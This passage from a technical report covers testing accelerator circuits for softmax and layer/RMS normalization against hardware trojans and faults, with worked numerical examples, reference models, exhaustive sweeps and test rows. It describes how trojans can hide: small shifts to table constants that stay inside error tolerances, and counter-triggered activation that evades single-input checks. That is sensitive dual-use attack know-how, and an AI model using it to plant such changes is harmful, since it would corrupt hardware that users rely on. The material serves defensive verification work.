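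In this design, each step divides the total between $w_i$ and $1 - w_i$, so the effective weights add up to 1 whatever the sigmoid returns. Checking the sum therefore cannot detect a wrong sigmoid entry. If the sigmoid returned 0.5 instead of 0.269 in the second step, the final weights would be 0.400, 0.400, 0.147 and 0.054. The error also enters the later shares through $\ln w_{i-1}$. It changes how the total weight is split between the scores before the faulty step and all the others, but the ratios within each group stay correct.

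The paper's algorithm listing has a minus sign before $\ln w_{i-1}$, but its derivation and equation have a plus sign. A reference model built from the listing would give 0.578 instead of 0.090 for the third share in the example.

The other detail is a shortcut for large differences. When $s_i - s_{i-1}$ is −6 or less, the unit sets the share close to 0 without calculating it, and when the difference is 11 or more, it sets the share close to 1. Alexandridis and colleagues regard the calculation as unnecessary outside this range. But for the scores 20, 5 and 17, the last difference is 12, so the rule gives the third value vector nearly all the weight, although its correct weight is 0.047. A trojan-free circuit that followed the printed rule exactly would therefore fail a comparison with ordinary softmax on this row. The two limits are also constants to check, because raising −6 to −1 would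 make the unit ignore many more scores.

#### Guaranteed normalization

The unit designed by Choi and colleagues computes the exponential from two small tables. It splits the distance $q$ from the maximum into multiples of 8 and a remainder:

$$e^{-q} = e^{-8a} \cdot e^{-r}$$

The table for $a$ has seven entries and the one for $r$ has eight, so 15 stored values cover 56 combinations. Anyone who can read out these values can quickly check them against the correct ones. Testing the outputs takes more thought, because every score less than 8 steps below the maximum uses the first entry of the table for $a$. If that entry were half its correct value, the exponentials of these scores would all be halved, and in a row with only such scores the division would cancel the error. The example row would therefore come out right if its distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are single steps. The test needs a row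 that also contains a score at least 8 steps below the maximum, and the format has to be precise enough to show that score's weight.

A custom divider finds the scaling factor for the row by shifting and subtracting. Choi and colleagues define the normalization error as the difference between 1 and the sum of the weights. They argue that this error matters little when a model only has to rank answers, but more when the score itself counts, as in language modeling. In their comparison, accuracy on a question-answering test fell by 0.01% with their design and by 0.49% with Softermax. They took the competing results from other papers, so normalization may not explain the whole gap.

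The guarantee that the weights sum to 1 applies to the correct design. An altered exp(0) would still leave the sum at 1, but an altered divider would break the guarantee. The accuracy tests also ran in 32-bit floating point, while the circuit uses 8-bit numbers. In a format with steps of 1/256, each weight in a row of 1,000 equal scores should be 0.001 but rounds to 0, so the weights sum to 0. The checker should therefore determine how far the sum may deviate in the finished circuit before setting a limit.

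### When a GPU uses two exponential circuits

On current GPUs, the dedicated circuit may compute only part of a softmax row. NVIDIA explains that the special function units compute the exponentials, using an instruction called MUFU.EX2, and that the much faster matrix circuits have to wait for them. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) reports that one compute block of a B200, a Blackwell GPU, can perform 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes attention software for training models on these chips, calculates that the exponentials alone take 1,024 cycles for a tile of 128 × 128 scores.

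In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri and colleagues reduce the wait by computing some of the exponentials on the ordinary multiply-add units. According to the project's description, the software does this with range reduction and a polynomial.

A trojan in the dedicated circuit would then affect fewer exponentials, but its errors could be easier to see. If this circuit doubles every result and the second of the four example scores goes to the multiply-add units instead, the weights become 0.730, 0.134, 0.099 and 0.036. The doubling no longer cancels because it affects only three of the four exponentials. An altered exp(0) in the dedicated circuit can also leave a row unaffected if the row's largest score goes to the multiply-add units.

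The owner can test both circuits by sending the same number through each and comparing the results, allowing for the normal difference between the methods. The polynomial's constants are part of the software, so anyone who can change the attention program can change them too. A fault in the multiply-add units would affect far more than softmax.

The split depends on the chip and the software. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, and *FLAMIA* turns the polynomial off in one 8-bit configuration on the B300 because it only slows the computation there. The dedicated circuit then handles the exponentials that the polynomial would have computed. A test result for one chip or program version therefore doesn't apply to another, and the owner should recheck the split after an update.

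Some accelerators are arranged differently. In chips built around a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbors, software usually sends the softmax steps to a separate vector unit, as *SystolicAttention* (2025) explains. Google's TPU and Amazon's NeuronCore are examples. In these chips, the checker has to examine the vector unit.

### How models react to altered weights

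Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing what a faulty softmax would do to a language model. They changed softmax in ten trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining them, and measured how well the models predicted the next token in encyclopedia text. They were looking for more efficient approximations, so their results are only indirect evidence about trojans.

Removing the smallest weights had little effect. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping only the largest half of the weights in each row raised perplexity by 0.131%, and keeping a quarter raised it by 0.828%. Keeping about 1% raised it by 90%. An altered table that sets very small exponentials to zero might therefore pass a quality test. But these perplexity measurements used blocks of only 2,048 tokens, and a task that depends on one detail in a much longer document could suffer more.

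The relative size of the large weights mattered much more. In the same model, Zhu and colleagues kept the scores above the row's average and gave them equal weight. In all 28 layers they tested, this made the predictions worse than softmax weights on the same scores did.

They also divided the range of scores into 21 intervals, one for each weight level, and made the intervals finer near the maximum. The ordinary error of the logarithmic weights rose by 27.9%, but the added prediction loss fell by 71.7%. This suggests that the entries near zero in an exponential table deserve the closest inspection.

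Flattening and sharpening the rows had different effects in different models, even when Zhu and colleagues adjusted both to cause the same average change in the weights. At the smaller of two settings, flattening did more damage in seven of the ten models, sharpening did more in two, and the result for the last was unclear. Neither a model's size nor the size of the change in its weights was enough to predict the damage.

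Zhu and colleagues also replaced the exponentials in FlashAttention-4 with two possible values for each power of two. For the example scores, this gives weights of about 0.646, 0.242, 0.081 and 0.030. Perplexity rose by 0.091% to 0.492% in five models. A legitimate program may therefore produce exponentials that differ from the correct ones by several percent. A checker needs to know which program is running before concluding that the chip is at fault.

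#### Studies of random faults

Many studies of random hardware faults disturb parts of the transformer other than softmax. *ATTNChecker* (2024) injected one error at a time into the matrix multiplications of four language models, chosen because they take up most of the computing time, and traced its effects through later operations. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) also disturbed only the inputs to matrix products and deliberately left the nonlinear functions fault-free. These experiments can show what a wrong score does after it enters softmax, but not what happens when the softmax circuit itself is faulty.

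*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected 5,000 random instruction-level faults per model and found that the output layer was the most vulnerable component. *FT-Transformer* (2025) cites an earlier study that found attention and nonlinear operations sensitive to soft errors. That finding is a reason for concern, but it doesn't isolate softmax from the rest of attention.

These faults are all temporary, so a low failure rate in such a study doesn't show that a model would tolerate a permanently wrong table entry. The defences have the same limitation. The checksum in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) covers softmax as well as the matrix products, but it is designed for random faults.

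### Trojans in transformer accelerators

A handful of searches found no published trojan aimed at a softmax unit. That is weak evidence that none exists, and one recent paper might be an exception.

Dharavath and colleagues published *Stealthy hardware trojans in AI accelerators* in IEEE Micro in 2026. Its subtitle names attacks on transformer, CNN and systolic architectures. *FINN-Tro* cites it as an attack on internal accelerator structures that severely reduces accuracy with very little added hardware. This description doesn't identify the altered circuit, which could be a multiplier, a softmax unit or something else. The paper isn't evidence about softmax until someone identifies that circuit.

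*FINN-Tro* tested its trojans in the last matrix-vector unit of two image classifiers, neither of which was a transformer. One version added 255 to the score of a chosen class from the fifth image onwards. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small color photographs. The paper also lists other attacks, which altered a model's parameters, the circuit that loads them, or the boxes that an object detector draws.

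A change like this before softmax can do as much harm as one inside it. If a trojan adds 5 to the last of the four example scores, making them 2, 1, 0 and 4, a fault-free softmax unit gives the last score a weight of 0.831 and the first a weight of 0.112. The checker can tell whether the change happened before or inside the unit by recording the scores as they enter it and calculating the expected weights from them with the reference model.

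## Examining a layer-normalization or RMS-normalization unit

The scores that enter softmax depend on the normalization unit. In most current transformers, this unit normalizes each token's vector before the attention layer projects it into queries, keys and values.

### The four stages

For the vector 1, 2, 3, 6, with every γ equal to 1, every β equal to 0 and a negligible ε, a layer-normalization unit does the following:

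1. Average the elements. The mean is 3.
2. Subtract the mean, which gives −2, −1, 0 and 3, and average the squares of these deviations. The variance is 14/4 = 3.5.
3. Compute the reciprocal square root of the variance, 1/√3.5 = 0.5345.
4. Multiply the deviations by this number, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Then multiply each element by its γ and add its β.

An RMS-normalization unit averages the squares of the elements themselves, which gives 12.5, and multiplies the elements by 1/√12.5 = 0.283. The outputs are 0.28, 0.57, 0.85 and 1.70.

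Many layer-normalization circuits compute the variance another way. Choi and colleagues sum the elements and their squares in the same pass, then subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. For the earlier example, this again gives 12.5 − 9 = 3.5. This method saves a second pass through the vector but loses precision when the mean is large compared with the spread. For 1,001, 1,002, 1,003 and 1,006, the unit subtracts 1,006,009 from 1,006,012.5. In bfloat16 both numbers round to the same value, so the variance becomes 0. Most units avoid this by using a wider format for the sums.

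The table shows calculated effects of single faults on the example vector.

| Fault | Outputs for 1, 2, 3, 6 |
|---|---|
| None | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| Mean of 2, variance from the deviations | −0.47, 0, 0.47, 1.89 |
| Mean of 2, variance from the squares | −0.34, 0, 0.34, 1.37 |
| Last deviation missing from the variance | −1.79, −0.89, 0, 2.68 |
| ε of 1 | −0.94, −0.47, 0, 1.41 |
| Reciprocal square root twice too large | −2.14, −1.07, 0, 3.21 |
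| Last γ twice too large | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 3.21 |

The same wrong mean has different effects in the two kinds of circuit. If the mean were too high, at 4, the circuit that subtracts the squared mean from the mean of the squares would give a negative variance, 12.5 − 16 = −3.5, which has no real square root. The designers have to specify what the unit returns in that case.

An altered ε mainly affects vectors with a small variance. With an ε of 1, the output for a vector with a variance of 0.01 is about ten times too small. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues include an ε in their printed formulas, so the checker also has to find out what their circuits do with a vector whose elements are all equal.

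The γ and β values are model parameters, and the chip loads them with the weights. The chip described in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) fetches its γ values into a buffer once per command and then uses them for every row. A wrong value in that buffer would distort one position in every vector until the next load.

### Computing the reciprocal square root

Most of the unit's own constants are in this stage. Designers can again use range reduction, because

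$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4^k f}} = \frac{2^{-k}}{\sqrt{f}}$$

The variance can be written as $4^k f$, where $k$ is a whole number chosen so that $f$ lies between 1 and 4. The circuit then needs to approximate the inverse square root only on that interval, and it shifts the result by $k$ places to divide by $2^k$. A variance of 56, for example, is 4² × 3.5, so its inverse square root is 0.5345/4 = 0.1336. If the final shift is off by one place, the result is exactly twice or half what it should be.

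#### Reading the answer from a table

*TerEffic* (2025) describes an accelerator on a programmable chip that computes the root mean square $r$ and uses it as the address in a table of $1/r$ values. One wrong entry in the table incorrectly scales every vector whose $r$ selects that entry, and no others.

The accelerator in *TriGen* (2026) looks up the reciprocal square root in a table. The same instruction also handles the exponential and SiLU, with flags selecting the function. RMS normalization needs both the "reciprocal" and "square root" flags. If the "reciprocal" flag were missing, the unit would multiply the example vector by 3.54 instead of 0.283, even though the table is correct.

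#### Newton steps

A smaller table is enough if it only has to supply a rough first guess. Newton's method then improves the guess $y$ for a variance $n$ with

$$y_{\text{new}} = \frac{y\,(3 - n y^2)}{2}$$

For $n$ = 3.5 and a first guess of 0.5, the steps give 0.5313, 0.53449 and 0.53452. *Reduction of Look Up Tables for Computation of Reciprocal of Square Roots* (2017) notes that the number of correct digits doubles at each step.

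The method corrects many errors in the table, but not all. A first guess that is half the correct value is still 13% too low after two steps. A first guess that is exactly twice the correct value gives the correct number with the wrong sign after one step, and further steps don't change it. All the normalized elements would then have the wrong sign. In general, the steps converge to the correct value only if the first guess is positive and less than about 1.73 times that value.

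The refinement steps can't correct an error in their own constants. If the 3 in the formula were 3.1, the result would settle 4.9% too high, whatever the table contained. A fault after the last correction also goes uncorrected. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* gives an example from a GPU's calculation of an ordinary reciprocal, where one flipped bit in the refinement turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

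The unit designed by Choi and colleagues uses a different form of the method:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(y + \frac{1}{y\,n}\right)$$

The circuit derives its first guess from the position of the highest 1 bit in the variance, so it needs no table of guesses. It finishes in two clock cycles. This form of the iteration can't change the sign of a positive guess. If the guess is off by a factor of two, two steps would reduce the error to 2.5%. The printed algorithm labels the result as the standard deviation and divides by it, but according to the text, the circuit multiplies by the reciprocal. A reference model that computed the reciprocal and then divided by it would give −3.74 for the first element instead of −1.07.

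Two correct units can disagree in the last digits because designs use different methods and numbers of steps. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) uses a table of 24 initial guesses and five Newton steps in fixed-point arithmetic. *IterL2Norm* (2024) avoids both division and square roots with an iteration that converges within five steps. It was more precise than the "fast inverse square root" in 11 of 18 comparisons.

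#### Integer iteration

I-BERT computes an integer square root and divides by it afterwards. Kim and colleagues start from a power of two, $2^{\lceil b/2 \rceil}$, where $b$ is the number of bits in the variance $n$, and repeat

$$x_{\text{new}} = \left\lfloor \frac{x + \lfloor n/x \rfloor}{2} \right\rfloor$$

until the result stops falling. The half brackets mean rounding down.

With an input step of 1/16, the example vector is 16, 32, 48, 96 and its variance is 896, a 10-bit number. The iteration starts at 32, goes to 30 and stops at 29, while the true root is 29.93. Dividing the deviations by 29 gives −1.10, −0.55, 0 and 1.66, so a correct unit with this input step returns values 3.2% too large. With a step of 1/256, the error is 0.2%.

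The constants here are the rules for choosing the starting value and for stopping. Kim and colleagues say that four iterations are enough for any 32-bit input. *I-ViT* (2022), a similar design for vision transformers, always runs ten so that every calculation takes the same time. The stopping rule can change the result. For a variance of 15, Kim and colleagues' rule returns 3, while the fixed ten iterations alternate between 3 and 4 and end on 4. Either result is acceptable, so the reference model has to follow the rule that the unit uses.

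*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* computes the square root one bit at a time, like long division, in exactly 24 steps. If the circuit stopped one step early, the root would lack its last bit and be half its correct value. The reciprocal and the whole normalized vector would then be twice their correct values.

### A scale that is twice too large

Doubled outputs from the normalization unit cause a larger error in attention. The example makes these assumptions:

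- Every β is 0, and the query and key projections add no bias.
- The fault affects all tokens alike, including the earlier ones whose keys are already in memory.
- The model adds nothing else to the attention scores and does not normalize the queries and keys again.
- The softmax unit works correctly.

Under these assumptions, doubling the normalized vectors doubles every query and every key. A score is a product of the two, so it becomes four times as large:

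$$\frac{(2q)\cdot(2k)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = 4\,\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the softmax example become 8, 4, 0 and −4. Softmax then gives the first item 98.2% of the weight instead of 64.4%, and the second 1.8% instead of 23.7%. The model almost stops mixing information from different tokens. If the scale were half the correct value, the scores would shrink to a quarter and the weights would flatten to 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%.

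On a chip with several normalization units, the fault may affect only the current token. That token's query doubles but the earlier tokens' keys do not, so the earlier tokens' attention scores double. If all four items are earlier tokens, the first gets 86.5% of the attention weight.

The values double as well, so the attention output is twice as large as it should be for its new weights. The model adds this output to the vector that runs through the network. The next normalization removes that vector's overall scale before the faulty unit doubles it again, so the factor doesn't grow to 4, 8 and 16 from block to block, but the effect of the changed attention weights does carry over to later blocks. Doubling the result of the final normalization, just before the output layer, doubles the scores of the candidate tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 69% and 31%.

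#### Models that normalize queries and keys

Some models, Qwen3 among them, apply RMS normalization to each query and key before multiplying them. With γ left out, a doubled query then gives

$$\frac{2q}{\sqrt{\text{mean}((2q)^2)+\varepsilon}} \approx \frac{q}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(q^2)}}$$

The factor of two cancels, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so the scores are correct again. The values still double because the model doesn't normalize them this way.

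The doubling cancels only if the second normalization is correct. If the same faulty unit performs it, the unit removes the first doubling but then doubles the queries and keys itself, so the scores are again four times too large. The checker therefore needs to know which circuit normalizes the queries and keys.

### Why one fault reaches the whole vector

A wrong segment in a scalar function affects only the elements that fall into its range. The altered PLAN intercept reached about 30% of standard normal inputs. In normalization, every element of the vector uses the same scale factor. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) writes the core of layer normalization as $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the vector of deviations and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ is a single number. If $\alpha$ is 10% too high, all 4,096 elements of a vector are 10% too large in magnitude before the unit adds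 β. A fault such as a wrong entry in TerEffic's table may still affect only a few vectors, but it changes every element of those vectors.

An error in one input element also affects the other outputs. If an earlier circuit changes the input from 1, 2, 3, 6 to 1, 2, 3, 60, a correct unit returns −0.62, −0.58, −0.54 and 1.73. The first three inputs are unchanged, but their outputs are now almost equal because the large element dominates both the mean and the variance.

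Trained models apparently use this effect. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), a few very large elements scale down all the others. These outliers have a very small γ, so they hardly appear in the output, but they still count in the sum of squares. In RMS normalization, an outlier that accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length multiplies the other elements by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

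A unit that clipped large squares would undo this. With $r$ = 0.9 and the outlier missing from the sum, the other elements would be 2.3 times too large. Vectors without outliers would still give correct results, so a comparison using only such vectors would not reveal the fault.

### Batch normalization in image networks

Batch normalization in a finished CNN needs none of these circuits. With the stored constants $\gamma$ = 1.5, $m$ = 2, $v$ = 4 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the formula reduces to

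$$1.5\cdot\frac{x-2}{2}+0.5 = 0.75x - 1$$

The designer can merge this into the preceding layer by multiplying that layer's weights by 0.75 and adjusting its bias. Kim et al. and *I-ViT* both point out that layer normalization can't be merged this way because its statistics change with every input.

To check batch normalization, the checker compares the stored constants, or the weights that now contain them. A wrong constant distorts one channel in every image. Reading out the constants isn't enough for layer normalization, because the sums and the square root depend on the input.

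### Evidence from faults and approximations

Five searches of preprints and the web found no published trojan aimed at a layer-normalization or RMS-normalization unit. The available experiments test accidental faults or deliberate approximations, and their results conflict on how sensitive normalization is to them.

#### Errors that enter the normalization unit

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, flipped bits in the results of matrix multiplications in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They varied the error rate, and they compared parts of the transformer block by flipping a high bit (the 30th) in 32-bit results. The most sensitive parts were the output projection of attention and the last multiplication of the feed-forward half, both of which are followed by a normalization. Xie and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to an outlier effect, in which one large error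 skews the mean and standard deviation and so changes the whole vector.

They also looked for the supply voltage at which each part used the least energy without losing too much quality. Lower voltages save energy but cause more errors. In OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B, the two sensitive parts needed 0.82 or 0.83 volts, while the others needed only 0.65 to 0.78.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, offer a different explanation. They flipped one bit per run in three models, each with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, they placed the fault in the last transformer block and asked the models yes/no questions. Faults in the last feed-forward multiplication did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8% in Phi, from 82.1% to 72.1% in DeepSeek and from 85.0% to 74.6% in Gemma. They attribute this to the multiplication compressing a long vector into a short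 one, which concentrates the error.

Both explanations fit the last feed-forward multiplication, because it shortens the vector and also feeds a normalization. The output projection of attention is a better test, because it doesn't shorten the vector in the models that Xie and colleagues used. They still found it sensitive, which favors their explanation. But the number format may also contribute. They convert some other results, such as the keys, back to 8 bits, which limits how large an error can become, while the output projection keeps its floating-point result.

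#### Errors inside the normalization step

Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in layer normalization and found it moderately resilient. Their method changes a value after the model has computed it, so the fault affects one element of the normalized vector but not the shared scale factor.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* found layer normalization to be the least vulnerable of four components in six small models. When a single flipped bit changed the output of a normalization step, the rate of wrong final answers was generally below 2%, compared with about 3 to 6% for attention and the feed-forward block. Faults at this level can reach the scale factor, but many of the flipped bits cause only tiny deviations, and each fault occurs only once.

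*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) injected faults into the individual additions and multiplications of nonlinear functions and reported little loss of accuracy at low error rates. That result doesn't apply to a permanently wrong scale, which is not a low error rate. Xie and colleagues excluded permanent faults because they considered them fairly easy to detect. That may be true of manufacturing defects, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a trojan.

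#### Approximate normalization

Approximations are a closer match for an always-on change because they act on every vector. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier design whose approximations of softmax, layer normalization and GELU together worsened a language model's perplexity by 13.68%. Approximating only softmax and GELU worsened it by 3.29%. Choi and colleagues conclude that approximating layer normalization caused most of the damage, although the three errors may have reinforced each other.

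With their own, more precise circuit design, the perplexity of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rose only from 13.72 to 13.74, again in 32-bit software. The two results suggest that a very small permanent error in normalization has little effect on a language model and a larger one noticeably degrades it, but they don't show how large an error the model can tolerate. To look for that limit, the owner can multiply the result of every normalization in a software copy of the model by 1.01, 1.1 and 2 in turn, before the model adds β, and measure the quality of the answers each time.

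## Testing a unit before it is accepted

An owner who knows how large an error a model can tolerate still has to check whether the delivered unit's errors exceed that limit. The obvious test, which accepts any output within a small tolerance of the true mathematical function, can miss a small malicious change.

### Exact expected outputs

Suppose a supplier promises that a PLAN sigmoid is never off by more than 0.02. The clean circuit meets this limit, with a largest error of 0.0189. An attacker then lowers the intercept of the segment that covers inputs from 1 to 2.375 by 1/128, or 0.0078. The errors in this segment, which ran from −0.0082 to +0.0189, now run from −0.0160 to +0.0111. The altered segment still passes a test against the 0.02 limit, and its largest error is smaller than before.

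This change affects the same 30% of standard normal inputs as the much larger one in the earlier example. In SiLU it lowers the average output by about 0.003, from roughly 0.21. That may well be harmless, but the tolerance test does not detect it. Comparing the outputs with the exact expected values does detect it, because with 8-bit inputs in steps of 1/16, 44 of the 256 outputs would be wrong.

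Xie and Su (2026) point out in *SFU-Sim* that NVIDIA's documents give an error limit for each function its special function units compute, but two circuits can both stay within that limit and return different bits for the same input. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers an inspector who checks what someone else's AI chips have computed. If the inspector accepts approximate matches, the chips' owner can hide messages or unreported software changes in the permitted differences.

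The checker needs a reference model that gives every output bit, ideally an independently written program from the supplier. That program also needs checking, because anyone who altered the circuit may have altered the program too. The checker can compare the program's constants with published ones, as for PLAN, or repeat the calculation that produced them.

#### Recovering a reference from the chip

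Xie and Su had no such program, so they worked out the arithmetic from the outputs of real GPUs. Their model covers 14 instructions, including the base-2 exponential, tanh, the reciprocal and the reciprocal square root. They compared it with three generations of GPU: an A100, a laptop RTX 4060 and an RTX PRO 5000. For 16-bit and 32-bit formats, they tried every possible input and found no mismatch.

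The model is a set of parabolas, so these recent GPUs at least behave like the older quadratic interpolators. To match every bit for sine and cosine, Xie and Su also had to find the number of segments (64), the precision of the constants (37 binary places) and how to model the squaring step. The outputs matched only when the model left out some of the smallest partial products, the one-bit products that a circuit adds up to form a square. Testing against a model with an ordinary square would therefore have flagged a clean chip as faulty.

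A model recovered in this way includes any always-on change, as does any measurement of the chip. Xie and Su used the same constants for all three GPUs, which is some evidence that none of the three has an always-on change of its own in the functions they share. This comparison would miss a change in NVIDIA's common design, because all three GPUs would have it.

#### Functions with only one right answer

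A buyer who can still influence the specification can also demand correct rounding, which means the unit must return the representable number closest to the true value. Anyone can then calculate the expected output without the designer's constants. A full function table needs no extra hardware to meet this demand, because the designer stores the rounded values.

Correct rounding usually makes computed functions slower. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (2026) compares correctly rounded software with versions that may be off by one step in the last digit. On two GPUs, the correctly rounded exponentials and logarithms ran at between 0.19 and 1.16 times the speed of the less exact ones. These are software results and don't show what correct rounding would require in a dedicated circuit.

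### Reading out the constants

A checker who has the approved constants can compare them with those in the unit if the hardware lets software read them back, as NVDLA does. Xie and Su report that an open-source project read the table entries of early NVIDIA GPUs through device registers, but that this method doesn't work on the modern GPUs they tested.

Without such access, the checker can infer the constants from the outputs. Each output is rounded, so it limits the unrounded value to a small interval, and many intervals together can leave only one possible set of constants.

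For example, a segment might compute $c + 9t$ in sixteenths and drop the fraction, for $t$ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The slope of 9 is known, but the intercept $c$ is not.

1. The first output is 10. The unrounded value must then be at least 160 and at most 175 sixteenths, so there are 16 candidates for $c$.
2. The next six outputs are 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14. Only 170 and 171 are compatible with all of them.
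3. The fourteenth output, for $t$ = 13, is 17. With $c$ = 171 it would be 18, so $c$ is 170.

Xie and Su used the same reasoning to find slopes and intercepts together. The constants for all eight 32-bit functions in their model take up less than 10 KB, so a computer can compare them with an approved list almost instantly.

Finding a wrong constant shows where the fault is and which inputs it affects, but the outputs still need to be tested even when the constants match.

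### Every input through every scalar function

A modern unit can plausibly return one result per nanosecond. The table compares that rate with a slower setup where a test program collects a million results per second.

| Input | Possible inputs | One result per nanosecond | One million results per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit number | 256 | 0.26 microseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| One 16-bit number | 65,536 | 66 microseconds | 0.07 seconds |
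| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 72 minutes |
| Eight 8-bit scores | $2^{64}$ | 585 years | 585,000 years |

There is no good reason to test a scalar function on only a sample of its inputs. The checker has to repeat the sweep of every input for each function, rounding mode and physical copy. For 6 functions, 4 modes and 64 copies, this takes a tenth of a second with 16-bit inputs at the faster rate, and just under two hours with 32-bit inputs.

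Xie and Su's procedure is a good model for the details. They counted any differing bit as a mismatch, including in the sign of a zero or the code for an invalid number. A sweep passed only if it had covered every input exactly once. They also planted a one-bit error in the comparison program's data to check that the program would report it, since a broken program that misses errors would give the same result as a perfect chip.

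They also inspected the machine instructions that the compiler produced. One version of the exponential, for example, halves any input below −126 before passing it to the special function unit, then squares the result. A reference model of the unit alone would give the wrong expected output for these inputs.

Storing the expected outputs takes a lot of space. At four bytes each, the outputs of one function for all 32-bit inputs take up 16 GiB. Cankaya mentions a table of only 4 GB for the exponential, which is one byte per input, so that table presumably stores the results in some shortened form. A program that calculates each expected output when the test needs it removes the need for a table.

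#### Repeating the sweep in another order

An ascending sweep tests every input, but in only one order, so it can miss behavior that depends on earlier inputs. A de Bruijn sequence can test short histories quickly. It contains every possible run of a given length exactly once, if its end is joined to its beginning. For 8-bit inputs, it covers all runs of three in 17 milliseconds and all runs of four in 4.3 seconds.

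Testing time grows quickly with wider inputs. Checking all pairs of 16-bit inputs takes 4.3 seconds, all sequences of three take a little over three days, and all sequences of four take 585 years.

### Chosen rows for softmax and normalization

Even a row of eight 8-bit scores has too many possible combinations to test them all, and real rows have hundreds or thousands of scores. The checker can instead choose rows that drive each stage through its whole range. The rows below come from the formulas, not from a published test suite, and nobody seems to have measured how many trojans they would catch.

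The exponential inside softmax can be tested with a row that has one top score and many copies of a lower score. One copy would be enough if the weights were not rounded, because the ratio of the two weights is the exponential of the difference between the scores. But with output steps of 1/256, the weight of a score 7 below the maximum rounds to zero, whether or not its exponential is correct. With 1,000 copies of that score, the top score should get a weight of 0.523, but it would get 0.354 if the stored value of exp(−7) were twice as large as it should be.

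To test the division, the checker can give $k$ positions the same top score and mask the rest. The sum is then exactly $k$, and each unmasked position should get a weight of $1/k$. Varying $k$ from 1 to the full row length tests the reciprocal circuit across its range.

Normalization allows an even simpler test. If half of the elements are $m+s$ and the other half are $m-s$, the mean is $m$ and the variance is $s^2$. Before applying γ and β, layer normalization should therefore return only 1 and −1, apart from the effects of rounding and ε. For 16-bit integers, with $m$ = 0 and 4,096 elements per vector, the checker can try every $s$ from 1 to 32,767 in 0.13 seconds at one element per nanosecond. If the scale is 10% too high, every output has magnitude 1.1.

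These vectors produce only variances that are perfect squares. Setting all but two of the $n$ elements to $m$ gives a variance of $2s^2/n$, which fills some of the gaps. The same vectors work for RMS normalization if $m$ is zero.

The reordering test for softmax needs no calculated answer, and neither do checks of these properties:

- Adding the same number to every softmax score should leave the weights unchanged.

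- Adding the same number to every element should not change the result of layer normalization, but it should change the result of RMS normalization.
- Doubling a vector should hardly change either kind of normalization, unless ε is large compared with the variance.

Rounding and overflow can cause small violations of each of these rules in a clean unit, and NOCTUA's variable scale causes larger ones. So the checker has to run the reference model on the same rows before treating a deviation as suspicious.

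#### Exact references for whole rows

Cankaya's work shows that row-wise functions can have bit-exact references too, at least on GPUs. A program on an ordinary processor reproduced the intermediate results of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. For the attention block, which includes softmax and RMS normalization, all 71 million values compared at a length of 4,000 tokens were identical. The feed-forward block, which includes RMS normalization and SiLU, matched on four GPU models.

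The order of the additions is the difficult part. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds back down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. To match the GPU, Cankaya had to copy the order in which it adds the squares in RMS normalization, the compiler's replacement of a division by a multiplication, and the point where each result becomes a 16-bit number. The order can also depend on the software version and on how many requests the chip processes together, so the checker has to record both.

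With an exact reference, the checker can add random rows and rows recorded from the owner's own models. Cankaya gives a formula for samples of this kind:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases with an error, $k$ is the number of cases checked and $P$ is the chance of finding at least one error. If one row in a thousand is wrong, 3,200 random rows have a 96% chance of finding the fault. If one row in a million is wrong, a 95% chance takes about three million rows. If only a single combination of eight 8-bit scores causes an error, random rows will almost certainly miss it.

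### Changes that wait

All these tests assume that the unit will behave later as it does in the test. They expose always-on changes because these are present from the first input. But a trojan may stay inactive until the unit has done a certain number of calculations, received a particular sequence of inputs or received a signal from elsewhere on the chip.

The trojan in *FINN-Tro* passed every check by FINN, the tool that generated the accelerators in that experiment. FINN can compare the circuit's result with the trained model's at several points along the way, but it uses a single input and resets the design each time. The trojan contains a counter and does nothing until the fifth image, so these comparisons never triggered it.

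The experiment covered three effects on the final scores. Each effect either occurred once every five images or began with the fifth image and continued from then on.

| Effect on the final scores | Digits, every fifth image | Digits, from the fifth image on | Photographs, every fifth image | Photographs, from the fifth image on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
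| Raises one class | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swaps two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lowers one class | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

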